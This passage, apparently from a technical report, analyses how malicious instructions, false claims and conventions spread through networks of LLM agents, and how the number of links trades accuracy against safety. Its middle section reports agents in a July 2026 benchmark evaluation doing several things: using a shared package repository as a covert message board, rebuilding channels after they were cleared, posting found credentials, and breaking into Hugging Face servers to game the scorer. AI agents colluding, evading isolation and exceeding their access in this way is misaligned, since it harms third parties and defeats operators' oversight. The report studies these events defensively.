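The values in the last column fall so quickly only because the neighbours make their mistakes independently. If all the neighbours copy the claim from the same web page, they are right or wrong together, and the agent adopts the false claim 10% of the time however many of them it reads. Even if only half of each neighbour's errors fall on questions that every neighbour gets wrong, five neighbours mislead the agent about 5% of the time, and adding another five hardly lowers that rate.

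The half-of-neighbours rule also assumes that clean neighbours count against the claim. An agent that has never encountered the claim usually says nothing about it, and its silence may not influence the agents it is linked to. If an agent adopts a claim after hearing it from any two sources, however many others stay silent, extra links only give the claim more ways to reach that agent. Cutting links makes agents easier to subvert when the clean neighbours would have addressed the same question, for example because several agents had each worked out an answer.

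### Clusters and complex contagion

Random long-range links speed up simple contagion, but they can stop complex contagion. In a ring where each agent reads its four nearest neighbours, two on either side, and adopts a claim once two of them hold it, two infected agents side by side can convert everyone. The next agent along reads both of them, the one after that reads the new convert and one of the original pair, and so on. If 1,000 agents each have four random neighbours instead, two linked infected agents share another neighbour less than 1% of the time, so the claim almost always stops with them.

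Banerjee and Moghaddas found a milder version of this difference among 30 agents running Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The claim, a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, was plausible enough to spread only some of the time. It reached 67% of agents on average in a clustered ring and 43% in a nearly random graph with the same number of links. With the somewhat larger Mistral-7B, the figures were 83% and 65%. They note that clustering has this effect only when agents rarely adopt a claim without reinforcement and nearly always adopt it with reinforcement.

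These rings have no real boundaries, because each neighbourhood overlaps the next. If separate clusters are joined by single bridges instead, the half-of-neighbours rule stops an agent with nine colleagues and one bridge from ever adopting a claim that arrives only over the bridge. This keeps out false claims from other clusters, but it also keeps out corrections when the agent's own cluster has already adopted a false claim.

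*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) shows how clusters of agents can keep different answers. In its experiments, sixteen Gemini 2.0 Flash agents played the naming game with ten letters instead of two words. Graphs with more clustering and longer paths ended up with more rival letters, although linked agents still matched in about 89% to 94% of meetings. An operator who checked only whether neighbouring agents agreed would have missed the disagreement between clusters. Agents that bridged different parts of a graph matched their partners less often than other agents, probably because they heard conflicting letters. Every agent had exactly three links, so the experiments don't show what happens when an operator removes links.

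### Fewer links and smaller attacking groups

Passaro and colleagues varied the number of links. The table gives the median share of randomly placed committed agents needed to overturn an established word. The preferred word is the one the model's populations tended to settle on when any two agents could meet.

| Model and established word | Four links each | Nearly even, 4.8 links on average | Uneven, 8.6 links on average | Fully connected |
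|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, preferred | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4, other | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o, preferred | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o, other | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B, preferred | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B, other | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, preferred | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, other | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

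For Phi-4's preferred word, an attacker needed less than half as many agents on the four-link graph as in the fully connected population. The researchers had predicted that sparser graphs would be easier to tip, and their tests supported this for five of the eight combinations of model and word, namely both words for Phi-4 and GPT-4o and the other word for QwQ. The order reversed for Llama's preferred word, and QwQ's preferred word showed no trend. So few committed agents could overturn Llama's other word that the graph made no significant difference.

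The sparse graphs may have been weaker because some agents had several attackers as neighbours by chance. If 12.8% of agents are committed and each agent has four random neighbours, about 8% of agents have at least two committed neighbours. These agents hear the new word from committed partners in about half of their conversations, and once they switch, they can help convert their other neighbours. In a fully connected population, every agent has only about 12.8% of its conversations with committed agents.

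This explanation applies only if agents keep the same partners. In the paper's mean-field theory, a four-link graph behaves like a fully connected population if its links change before every meeting. Rotating agents' partners might therefore protect a convention, but it would also keep exposing new agents to a malicious instruction, as random pairing did in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

A moderate number of links per agent may be enough to resist subversion. QwQ populations with four links per agent took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree on a word as fully connected ones, but those with 16 links took at most 1.8 times as long. Passaro and colleagues did not measure critical shares at 16 links, so it is unknown whether resistance to attack recovers as quickly as speed does when links are added.

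The choice of model matters more than the number of links. In the fully connected populations of *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), the committed group had to be from 2% to 67% of the population to overturn the established habit, depending on the model. In the objection to sparse graphs, links matter mainly because they carry evidence, which the naming game leaves out. Neither word is correct, so no agent can offer evidence against the committed group, and the extra links protect only by repeating the established habit.

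### How language models respond to their peers

The usual sign of complex contagion is an S-shaped response, which changes little at first and then rises steeply as more peers agree. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found this shape when they gave a model an earlier yes-or-no answer, told it how many of its ten peers disagreed, and asked again. Their 45 questions covered green energy, mandatory vaccination and responsible AI.

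Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini changed its answer even when only a minority did. If these shares hold in smaller groups, a Gemini agent with five neighbours changes its answer when four disagree, and a Gemini agent with two neighbours changes its answer when both disagree. Cutting its links from five to two therefore halves the number of infected neighbours needed to change its answer, from four to two. For a GPT-4o-mini agent with two neighbours, one infected neighbour would probably be enough.

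The threshold also depends on the claim. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's tests, Mistral-7B had an even chance of accepting a plausible forecast when about two of ten peers endorsed it. It took about five endorsements for a borderline forecast and nearly all ten for an implausible one. Qwen agents with a credulous persona accepted claims after a single endorsement, while those with a hardened persona never accepted them, so an operator's instructions can turn complex contagion into simple contagion or stop it. The standard instructions in these tests told agents to accept a claim if enough trusted peers did, so the S-shape is weaker evidence of how the models behave by default.

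Instructions complicate other results too. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports that 55% to 65% of GPT-4o-mini agents conformed in groups of 10 to 40, but the dissenting agents had been told to share their thoughts "while fitting in". In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share that gave in to their peers ranged from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for a Llama model. For comparison, people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments gave in about 32% of the time when everyone else gave the same wrong answer, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

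A single peer can also be very persuasive. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, had seven open models label texts, for example as sarcastic or literal. Each model then saw one peer's opposite label with an explanation, and labelled the text again. On a scale where 0 means no influence and 1 a complete shift towards the peer's label, most pairs of models scored above 0.5. Even a confident model could be swayed. Gemma 27B chose the same label all ten times for nearly every sarcasm text, but was the most easily influenced model. Some models instead became more certain of their original label, in 7% to 15% of cases on average, depending on the task.

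This result fits simple contagion and the half-of-neighbours rule equally well, because the model saw only one peer, which was therefore all of its neighbours. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to keep one dissenting peer and add others that support the original label. Under either explanation, the result is a reason not to cut an agent down to a single source.

Agents may count messages rather than sources. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's letter game, the best predictor of an agent's choice was how often its recent partners had used each letter. The agent's memory listed past choices without naming the partners, so three meetings with one partner looked the same as one meeting with each of three. An infected agent that sends messages often could therefore look like a majority. Showing the sender's name gives the receiving agent a chance to notice the repeats, though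 it may still fail to discount them.

None of these peer-pressure experiments tested malicious instructions. *Share-Borne AI Virus* provides better evidence on those, and in it a single infected document was usually enough. Malicious instructions therefore seem to spread more like a simple contagion, whereas an agent's adoption of an answer or convention often depends on how many peers agree.

### Consensus after the attack, and attacks in stages

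Links between agents can protect false answers as well as correct ones. Banerjee and Moghaddas added committed agents until the rest of the population believed a false claim, then gradually removed them. Belief stayed at 100% after the last committed agent was removed, because each remaining agent still saw all its peers agreeing. Isolating the original attackers would not have corrected the others, so an operator would need to reset many agents together or bring in evidence from outside the group.

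An attacker may also need fewer agents if it proceeds in stages. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Indirect tipping*, using the naming game with four open models and eight names of emotions. The number of committed agents needed to replace one word with another depended strongly on the pair of words and the direction of the change. In DeepSeek populations, 3% were enough for one replacement, while the reverse took more than 63%.

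Because of these differences, changing a population's word can require fewer committed agents if the population first moves to a third word. Suppose committed agents must make up 40% of the population for a direct change, but only 15% to move it to an intermediate word and 20% to move it from there to the target. One group that makes both changes in turn needs 20%, and two separate groups need 35% between them. Such routes were rare. Fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate word required fewer committed agents in total than the direct change, although some made possible a change that no committed group could achieve directly.

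The population doesn't always have to settle on the intermediate word before the committed group switches to its real target. In one Qwen population with three words available, a committed group of 14% succeeded by briefly promoting one alternative, which weakened the established word, and then switching to its target. A direct attack would have needed 17%. Switching too early left the established word in place, and switching too late left the population on the intermediate one.

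Flint and colleagues used only fully connected populations, so they did not test whether removing links makes staged attacks easier. It might, because clustered graphs preserve more rival conventions, some of which an attacker could use as intermediate steps. But the attacker would also have to convert clusters that rarely interact with one another. The study does show that staged attacks can succeed even in a fully connected population, and that testing only one direct challenge can overstate how secure a convention is.

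### Fewer links or more independent sources

| Threat | What an attack or fault needs | What helps more |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | Often a single exposure | Fewer links |
| Leak of private data | One route to the attacker | Fewer links |
| Unsafe plan passed on as unfinished work | Sometimes a single handoff | Fewer handoffs of raw work |
| False claim that other agents can check | Often several agreeing sources | More independent sources |
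| New convention pushed by a minority | Enough influence over agents' conversations | More links, for most models tested |
| Lost or damaged evidence | Failure of the only route | A second independent route |

Separating instructions from checks often lets an operator combine the sparse graph favoured in the top half of the table with the additional sources favoured in the bottom half. In this design, agents exchange free text over few links. For an important factual question, an agent also consults five others in different clusters, each of which examines the original evidence and returns one option from a fixed list. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, at least three of the five agree on the same wrong option less than 1% of the time.

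The checks add little if all five agents run the same model and read the same page, or if they see the team's answer before forming their own. Asking for help can also be dangerous, because an agent that pastes a suspicious message into its request exposes five more agents to an attack that may succeed by subverting just one of them. The fixed fields suggested earlier for bridges would reduce this risk, but the evidence may still contain an instruction.

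## Do the boundaries between agents hold in practice?

The calculations so far assume the graph is known, but operators usually have only a diagram of the links they intended. Suppose 1,200 agents are meant to work in isolation. The diagram has no arrows between them, so its spectral radius is 0 and, according to the diagram, no infection can pass between agents. If all of them can read and write the same cache, the effective graph has an arrow from every agent to every other, for a total of 1,438,800 arrows and a spectral radius of 1,199.

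Agents may not use every path their tools make available, so Wu and colleagues distinguish these paths from actual contacts, which occur only when one agent reads what another wrote. The available paths limit how far an infection can spread, and the contacts determine how fast it spreads.

Running agents one after another does not isolate them if they share files, because the files can remain after the agents that wrote them have stopped. Agents can also communicate through systems outside the operator's control. Wu and colleagues describe a separate episode in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki, where they exchanged answers and ways around restrictions.

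### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. They were supposed to work alone, but all of them fetched software from the same internal package repository. An agent with permission to install packages could also leave short texts there for others to read, so the repository, which OpenAI intended as a source of packages, became a hub connecting all the agents.

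Two reports from August 2026 describe what followed. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three researchers examined about 1,300 transcripts over six days at OpenAI's offices.

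| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the repository asking for a missing file. Other agents find such notes and add their own. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a message board in the repository. They let the evaluation continue. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity makes the repository unavailable. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages. |
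| 8 July | Agents set up new boards in the rebuilt repository. |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posts them on the main board. |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others join the attack. |
| 12 July | Many agents stop running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents. |
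| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack and stop the evaluation. |

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Agents were joining more slowly by then, and many more joined only when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

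The repository could have connected all the agents, but at most 6% of them used the board, assuming "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer it let them work.

Most agents on the board joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them took part. About 700 agents took part in total. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack.

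### A coordinator that others could replace

The agent that founded the main board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. This successor became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from close to 20% on 9 July to about 5% two days later.

This coordinator's influence reached beyond the agents it messaged because they delegated parts of their work to others. Of 30 randomly sampled runs, nine (30%) had at some point received work that traced back to it, though a sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 49%.

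Agents other than the coordinator led the attack on Hugging Face, so isolating the coordinator would probably not have prevented it. All eleven agents that the investigators' analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early on 12 July, and activity then fell sharply. This does not clearly show the effect of removing hubs, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same time and the attack had produced little that the agents could use.

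The repository was a more important hub than any agent, because nearly all assignments passed through it. An operator could have cut most of the links by closing the repository, without working out which agents were in charge.

### How far was this contagion?

Besides contagion, a shared motive could explain the agents' behavior, because many of their tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model in its internal evaluations. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

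The agents also discovered how to communicate independently of one another. The founder of the main board did not know that others had set up a board elsewhere in the repository about five hours earlier. Shared training may explain why several agents had the same idea. OpenAI found that some of its models, including the research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, had occasionally used improvised channels during training, and that training had reinforced this behavior. Copies of such a model would tend to look for channels in the same places.

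The timing of the attack suggests that agents influenced each other. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, after one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and another posted a working copy of the method. Hundreds of agents are unlikely to have found the same method independently within a few hours.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

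| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| A direct assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of these agents were not following a direct order, but an agent can read about a plan and adopt it without being told to. One agent's reasoning reflected both the common motive and the influence of other agents: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

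The spread of personal mailboxes, a harmless habit on the board, shows what evidence of transmission would look like. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. The next day, an agent looked at a mailbox that was seven minutes old, described it in its reasoning as a new convention and made its own. Only the last case is clearly a copy, because the transcript shows the agent looking at an existing mailbox before making one.

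The same method could show how the attack spread if it had data on agents that did not join. The main analysis covers only agents that used the board, so it cannot show how many others saw the board and moved on, or what agents with impossible tasks did if they never found it. Without that data, nobody can calculate an adoption probability or a reproduction number for the incident. A reproduction number would also describe the spread poorly, because hundreds of agents could read a single post directly instead of receiving it through a chain of handoffs.

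Most plausibly, the agents already wanted to cheat and the board spread the means of doing so. Without it, many would probably have kept trying on their own. One agent found both the credentials and the first way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, so isolation might not have prevented every intrusion. But a request on the board had probably prompted that agent's search, and isolation would have made it much harder for 700 agents to join in. Wijk and colleagues also judge that the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to give the others information.

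Agents also used the board to restrain one another, though rarely. One agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

These findings depend heavily on AI analysis. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, a model which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no time to check the classification of motives in detail.

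### The June alert and OpenAI's changes

OpenAI had a chance to intervene on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, when a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the repository as a message board and a route to other systems. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognise the board or its significance.

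The rebuild on 6 July erased the messages, but all the agents could still reach the repository. OpenAI also blocked several vulnerable functions and withdrew the shared credentials that agents had used for the earlier board. Less than three days later, agents were exchanging messages through a different function of the same repository. Clearing a hub removes harmful content, but agents can put it back if they can still write to the hub.

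The agents also had other channels, including outside services where they shared files. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages in the repository. That figure measures how much the agents used the board, not how many agents would have stayed connected without it. If two channels each connect every agent, closing one leaves the effective graph unchanged.

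After linking its agents to the attack, OpenAI removed the repository from this research environment altogether. In August it announced further changes to its research networks:

- It is restricting outgoing connections to a short list of approved destinations.
- High-risk agents may not reach the internet directly or through another service, apart from a controlled service that supplies stored web content.
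- These agents have to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls around the machine and around the larger cluster of computers.
- Agents and compromised services should be unable to change their own network boundaries.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

The last change addresses the cause of this incident most directly, because the agents communicated through a supporting service. Removing internet access alone would not have stopped them from writing to one another.

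OpenAI is also expanding its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The main July board had 53 authors after three hours, so a pause within one hour of the first message would have come while the board was still small. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made this assessment itself, after the incident.

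OpenAI's report calls communication between agents "not inherently problematic", and the company trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool. An operator can record and shut down a channel that it provides, which is much harder to do with a channel it doesn't know about.

But the official tool may have contributed to the problem. OpenAI believes that training with the tool taught agents that collaboration helps, and that they then collaborated where they didn't have it. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Operators who train agents to collaborate should therefore expect some agents to look for gaps in any boundary between them.

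### An audit of public evaluation software

OpenAI's repository was internal, but similar gaps exist in software that anyone can download. Wu and colleagues at Tencent examined 14 ways of deploying agents for evaluation, drawn from 15 public code repositories. They read the default settings and published configurations, and ran five practical tests. Several cases involved containers, which give each program its own files and processes on a shared computer.

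| Software | What the team examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Two containers with default settings | One container could read data from the other |
| Harbor | Two containers on separate networks | The attempt to read data failed |
| Inspect | The settings it generates for containers | Networking is switched off |
| WebArena, run through BrowserGym | Websites and accounts that several agents share | A possible channel, although scheduling limits overlap between tasks |
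| SWE-bench Pro | Files from two attempts at the same task | One attempt could overwrite the other's files during scoring |
| τ-bench, retail tasks | Data for two separate trials | Each trial had its own copy |

In the mini-SWE-agent test, the team placed freshly generated markers in one container and read them from the other, using only the tools an agent would have. All three markers arrived intact. Before the transfer, an attempted read had failed, so the receiving container did not already have the data. In the Harbor test, the sender could read its own marker but the receiver could not, which shows that the marker existed and that the network blocked it.

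Both programs run agents in separate containers, but this does not guarantee isolation, which also depends on how the software connects the agents. Results for one benchmark may not carry over to another laboratory, because teams run the same benchmark on different infrastructure.

The tests show which paths were open, but not how often agents would find or use them. No language model took part, and the team gave the receiving container the sender's network address, which an agent would have to discover. The audit also covered a selection of deployments, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

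### Mapping the effective graph with markers

An operator can use the same kind of test to map a whole system before the real agents start:

1. Give every test environment its own random marker, a string that means nothing and appears nowhere else.
2. Check that no environment can already find another's marker.
3. From each environment, write the marker to every place that an agent's tools can reach, such as shared folders, caches, websites and network services.
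4. From every environment, search all readable places for the other markers.
5. Draw an arrow from A to B wherever B finds A's marker, and compare the result with the intended graph.
6. Shut down the environments, start new ones and search again, to find paths that connect successive runs.

Because each marker is unique, one round of 1,200 writes and 1,200 searches covers all 1,438,800 possible arrows. A smaller test may be enough to find the largest gaps. A test with only two environments will reveal a service that connects every agent, if the tester tries that service. If a channel connects 1% of pairs, testing 300 random pairs gives a 95% chance of finding it. A sample of that size would probably miss a channel that connects only two agents.

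The operator also has to check indirect paths between agents, since content from A may reach C through B even if C never finds A's marker directly. Limiting message length offers little protection. On the July board, agents split about 6,000 files across more than a million short entries.

The test only finds paths that the tester tries. Agents could create the July board with only permission to install packages, so a thorough test of the repository could have found that channel. Their route to the internet relied on a previously unknown vulnerability, which a fixed list of checks would probably have missed. To look for such routes, an operator can ask capable agents in a closed test environment to pass the marker by any means they can find. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments for weaknesses.

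A marker also doesn't measure whether the recipient would act on a harmful message. That requires a separate test, such as Tencent's benchmark of unsafe handoffs. Once the real agents are running, logs of what each one reads can show which open paths they use.

Operators have to repeat the marker test whenever they change a shared service. OpenAI brought its rebuilt repository online on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations the next day. Repeating the test before the evaluations resumed, with two environments and a search of everything an agent could write to, might have found the path that agents were using by 8 July.

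## How much connectivity can be cut before joint work breaks down?

If an operator keeps removing links at random, the communication graph eventually breaks into pieces. In a large random graph, where every possible link exists with the same small probability, this happens when the mean degree falls below 1. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved this around 1960, and it can be explained by modeling a message's spread as a branching process. In such a graph, the average number of further links from an agent reached over one link equals the mean degree. If that number is below 1, a message runs out of new agents after a few handoffs, even if every agent passes it on faithfully.

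On the same graph, an infection that crosses each link with probability T has R0 = T × c, if recovered agents cannot be reinfected. At T = 0.15, it dies out when c is below 6.7. Between one and 6.7 links per agent, most messages can travel far but this infection cannot. At T = 1 this range disappears, because any graph connected enough for messages to travel far also lets the infection spread.

Joint work usually fails well before the graph splits into disconnected pieces. The table describes a random graph of 1,000 agents in which each handoff preserves an important detail 95% of the time. The number of handoffs is a rough estimate.

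| Mean links per agent | Agents in the largest piece | Handoffs between two of them | Chance that the detail arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 10 | 60% |
| 4 | 98% | 5 | 77% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 3 | 86% |

A planned graph can connect the same agents with fewer links than a random one. A ring connects all 1,000 agents with two links each, although a message to the opposite side needs 500 handoffs. Planning also lets an operator keep the links a job needs. If a job depends on ten particular links and the operator instead deletes a random tenth of all links, all ten survive only 35% of the time.

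### A minimum and a maximum number of links

Niu and colleagues prove a theorem about when a graph can be both accurate enough and safe enough. To model accuracy, they give every agent a question with two possible answers. Each agent takes the majority view among its own opinion and those of its k neighbours, tossing a coin if there is a tie. The k + 1 opinions are independent, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. More opinions generally make the majority more reliable, so an accuracy target sets a minimum number of links per agent, k_min. This minimum is always even, because adding one opinion to an odd number can only turn a one-vote majority into a tie, which doesn't improve accuracy on average.

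For the safety side, q is again the probability that an agent adopts the harmful content per exposure, and τ is the number of exposures that one link carries during an infectious period. With two-way links, the reproduction number is q × τ × the spectral radius. The proof then takes five steps:

1. Every agent needs at least k_min links, so the mean number of links is at least k_min.
2. The spectral radius is at least the mean number of links. To see why, give every agent a number, multiply the two numbers at the ends of each link, add up these products and double the total. Then divide by the sum of the squared numbers. For two-way links, the spectral radius is the largest result that any choice of numbers can produce. If every number is 1, the result is twice the number of links divided by the number of agents, which is the mean degree.
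3. The reproduction number is therefore at least q × τ × k_min.
4. If q × τ × k_min is 1 or more, no graph that meets the accuracy target keeps the reproduction number below 1.
5. If it is less than 1, a graph in which every agent has exactly k_min links meets both requirements, because its spectral radius is exactly k_min. No other graph that meets the target has a lower reproduction number.

Such a graph always exists if the group is large enough, because k_min is even. The operator can arrange the agents in a circle and link each one to its k_min/2 nearest neighbours on each side. If every agent has the same number of links, the graph satisfies both requirements exactly when that number is at least k_min and less than 1/(q × τ).

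Niu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time, a target of 90% and τ = 0.12. The table shows the results of their formulas for several numbers of links.

| Links per agent | Accuracy of the majority | Adoption probability at which infections start to grow |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76.5% | None |
| 8 | 82.8% | None |
| 14 | 88.7% | 0.60 |
| 16 | 90.1% | 0.52 |
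| 24 | 94.0% | 0.35 |
| 30 | 95.8% | 0.28 |

Each agent needs at least 16 links to meet the accuracy target. At q = 1/6, even the complete graph is safe. At q = 1/3, graphs with 16 to 24 links per agent are both accurate and safe. Once q reaches about 0.52, no graph is both. At q = 2/3, every graph that meets the target has a reproduction number of at least 1.28.

Making each agent slightly more accurate can widen the range a great deal. If each agent is right 70% of the time instead of 65%, eight links are enough to reach the 90% target, and the reproduction number is 0.96, just below 1, even if agents adopt every false claim they receive. At 80% accuracy, four links are enough. If the agents stay at 65% accuracy, lowering the target to 85% reduces the requirement to ten links.

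The theorem also requires every agent to reach the target, but often only the agent that writes the final answer has to be reliable. In that case, sixteen agents can send it their opinions over one-way links without reading one another's. The final answer is still 90% accurate, and a compromised agent can infect only the one that writes the answer. But if every agent has to read 16 others, one-way links don't help, because the spectral radius is still at least 16.

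The upper limit assumes that exposure per link is fixed. It disappears if senders divide a fixed budget among recipients, and it can mislead for claims that agents adopt only when several sources agree. The lower limit assumes that agents make mistakes independently, which is a harder condition to satisfy.

### When agents make the same mistakes

If the errors of any two agents have correlation r, N opinions are worth only about

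N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts that are worth 2.6 at r = 0.3. The 17 opinions in the 32-agent example would be worth 2.9 at that correlation, and no number of links could raise this above 3.3. Three independent opinions give an accuracy of 72%, which is far from the 90% target.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a ceiling on the accuracy of a majority vote with unlimited voters. In its model, each voter errs when a hidden score falls on the wrong side of a cutoff, and the scores are correlated because they have a component in common. For voters that are right 65% of the time, the ceiling is 96% at a correlation of 0.05, 90% at 0.09 and 76% at 0.3. At correlations above 0.09, no number of voters can reach the example's 90% target, so k_min does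 not exist.

Measured correlations are often much higher than that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied panels of language models that evaluate other models' output. The panels levelled off at 2.3 to 3.1 effective votes, depending on the dataset, and judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

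Using better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. Upgrading the models makes each opinion more reliable but may make the opinions less independent.

Voting works better when a problem has many possible wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that wrong answers to open-ended problems may scatter while right ones agree, so the right answer can win with less than half of the votes. Voting lacks this advantage on a legal question with one tempting wrong option, because the wrong votes can all go to that option.

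Cutting links also reduces accuracy less when the sources' errors are correlated. If five sources already contain nearly all the independent information available, a sixth adds another route for an infection without making the answer much more accurate. An operator who finds that accuracy levels off at five sources can remove the rest with little loss, although the team may never reach the accuracy the operator wanted.

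### Accuracy with fewer links

*Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) measured how cutting links affects accuracy in debates among six agents. Each agent first answered alone. In later rounds it read its neighbours' previous answers and revised its own, and a majority vote settled any disagreement that remained. Every graph started from the same first answers, so that differences came from the debate. The table gives the share of correct answers.

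| Links per agent | Competition maths, GPT-3.5 | School maths, GPT-3.5 | Maths with images, GPT-4o | Input text saved on competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (complete graph) | 64.0% | 84.5% | 58.2% | – |
| 4 | 67.5% | 83.5% | 57.8% | 15% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 86.5% | 55.4% | 29% |
| 2 (ring) | 66.0% | 84.5% | 59.4% | 42% |
| 0 (vote only) | 60.0% | 80.0% | 53.0% | – |

Each experiment used only 100 questions, so differences of two or three percentage points mean little. Agents with two links each did about as well as agents with five, but the table doesn't show that sparse debate is better. Removing every link lowered accuracy more, by four to five percentage points compared with the complete graph, although voting alone still produced most of the correct answers.

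Li and colleagues offer two explanations. The first comes from a test on three questions, in which they varied how many reference answers an agent saw and how many of those were right. More references helped when most were right but misled the agent when most were wrong, so extra links did harm on the hardest question. The second is that debates on sparse graphs took longer to reach agreement, which gave agents more rounds to find mistakes. An operator who cuts links should therefore expect to allow more rounds, which also give an infection more time to spread.

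In another test, a team of five weaker agents and one stronger agent was right 67.0% of the time when the stronger agent was at the hub, and 65.8% when the stronger agent had a single link. This fits the earlier advice to protect hubs first.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the harm and benefit of links separately in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They had a team of six GPT-3.5 agents answer questions from a general knowledge test, starting with every agent linked to every other and removing random links until only a chain remained. To measure harm, they forced one agent to give a wrong answer on 500 questions that the team normally got right, and checked whether the team's answer changed. To measure benefit, they gave one agent the right answer on 500 other questions that the team normally got wrong.

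By the study's measure, a wrong answer had up to 19% less influence in the chain than in the complete graph, and a right answer had 10.5% more influence in the complete graph than in the chain. Accuracy was highest at moderate sparsity, between these two extremes. The measure divides each agent's influence by the square root of its number of links, so it understates how differently the two graphs behave. If all agents were equally influential, the same figures would mean that introducing either a wrong or a right answer changed the team's answer about twice as often in the complete graph as in the chain. The chain would then reduce the spread of useful corrections about as much as it reduced the spread of errors.

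Shen and colleagues recommend many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones. Following this advice requires knowing in advance which agents are accurate, and a confident infected agent might look accurate. They also found that graphs designed by two pruning methods did no better than random graphs of moderate sparsity. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) reports that sending messages to randomly chosen, distinct peers improves the cost-efficiency of sparse debate. An operator can therefore start with a simple sparse graph, but should keep each agent's partners fixed where infection is a concern, since changing partners gives an infection new agents to reach.

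### Speed of agreement

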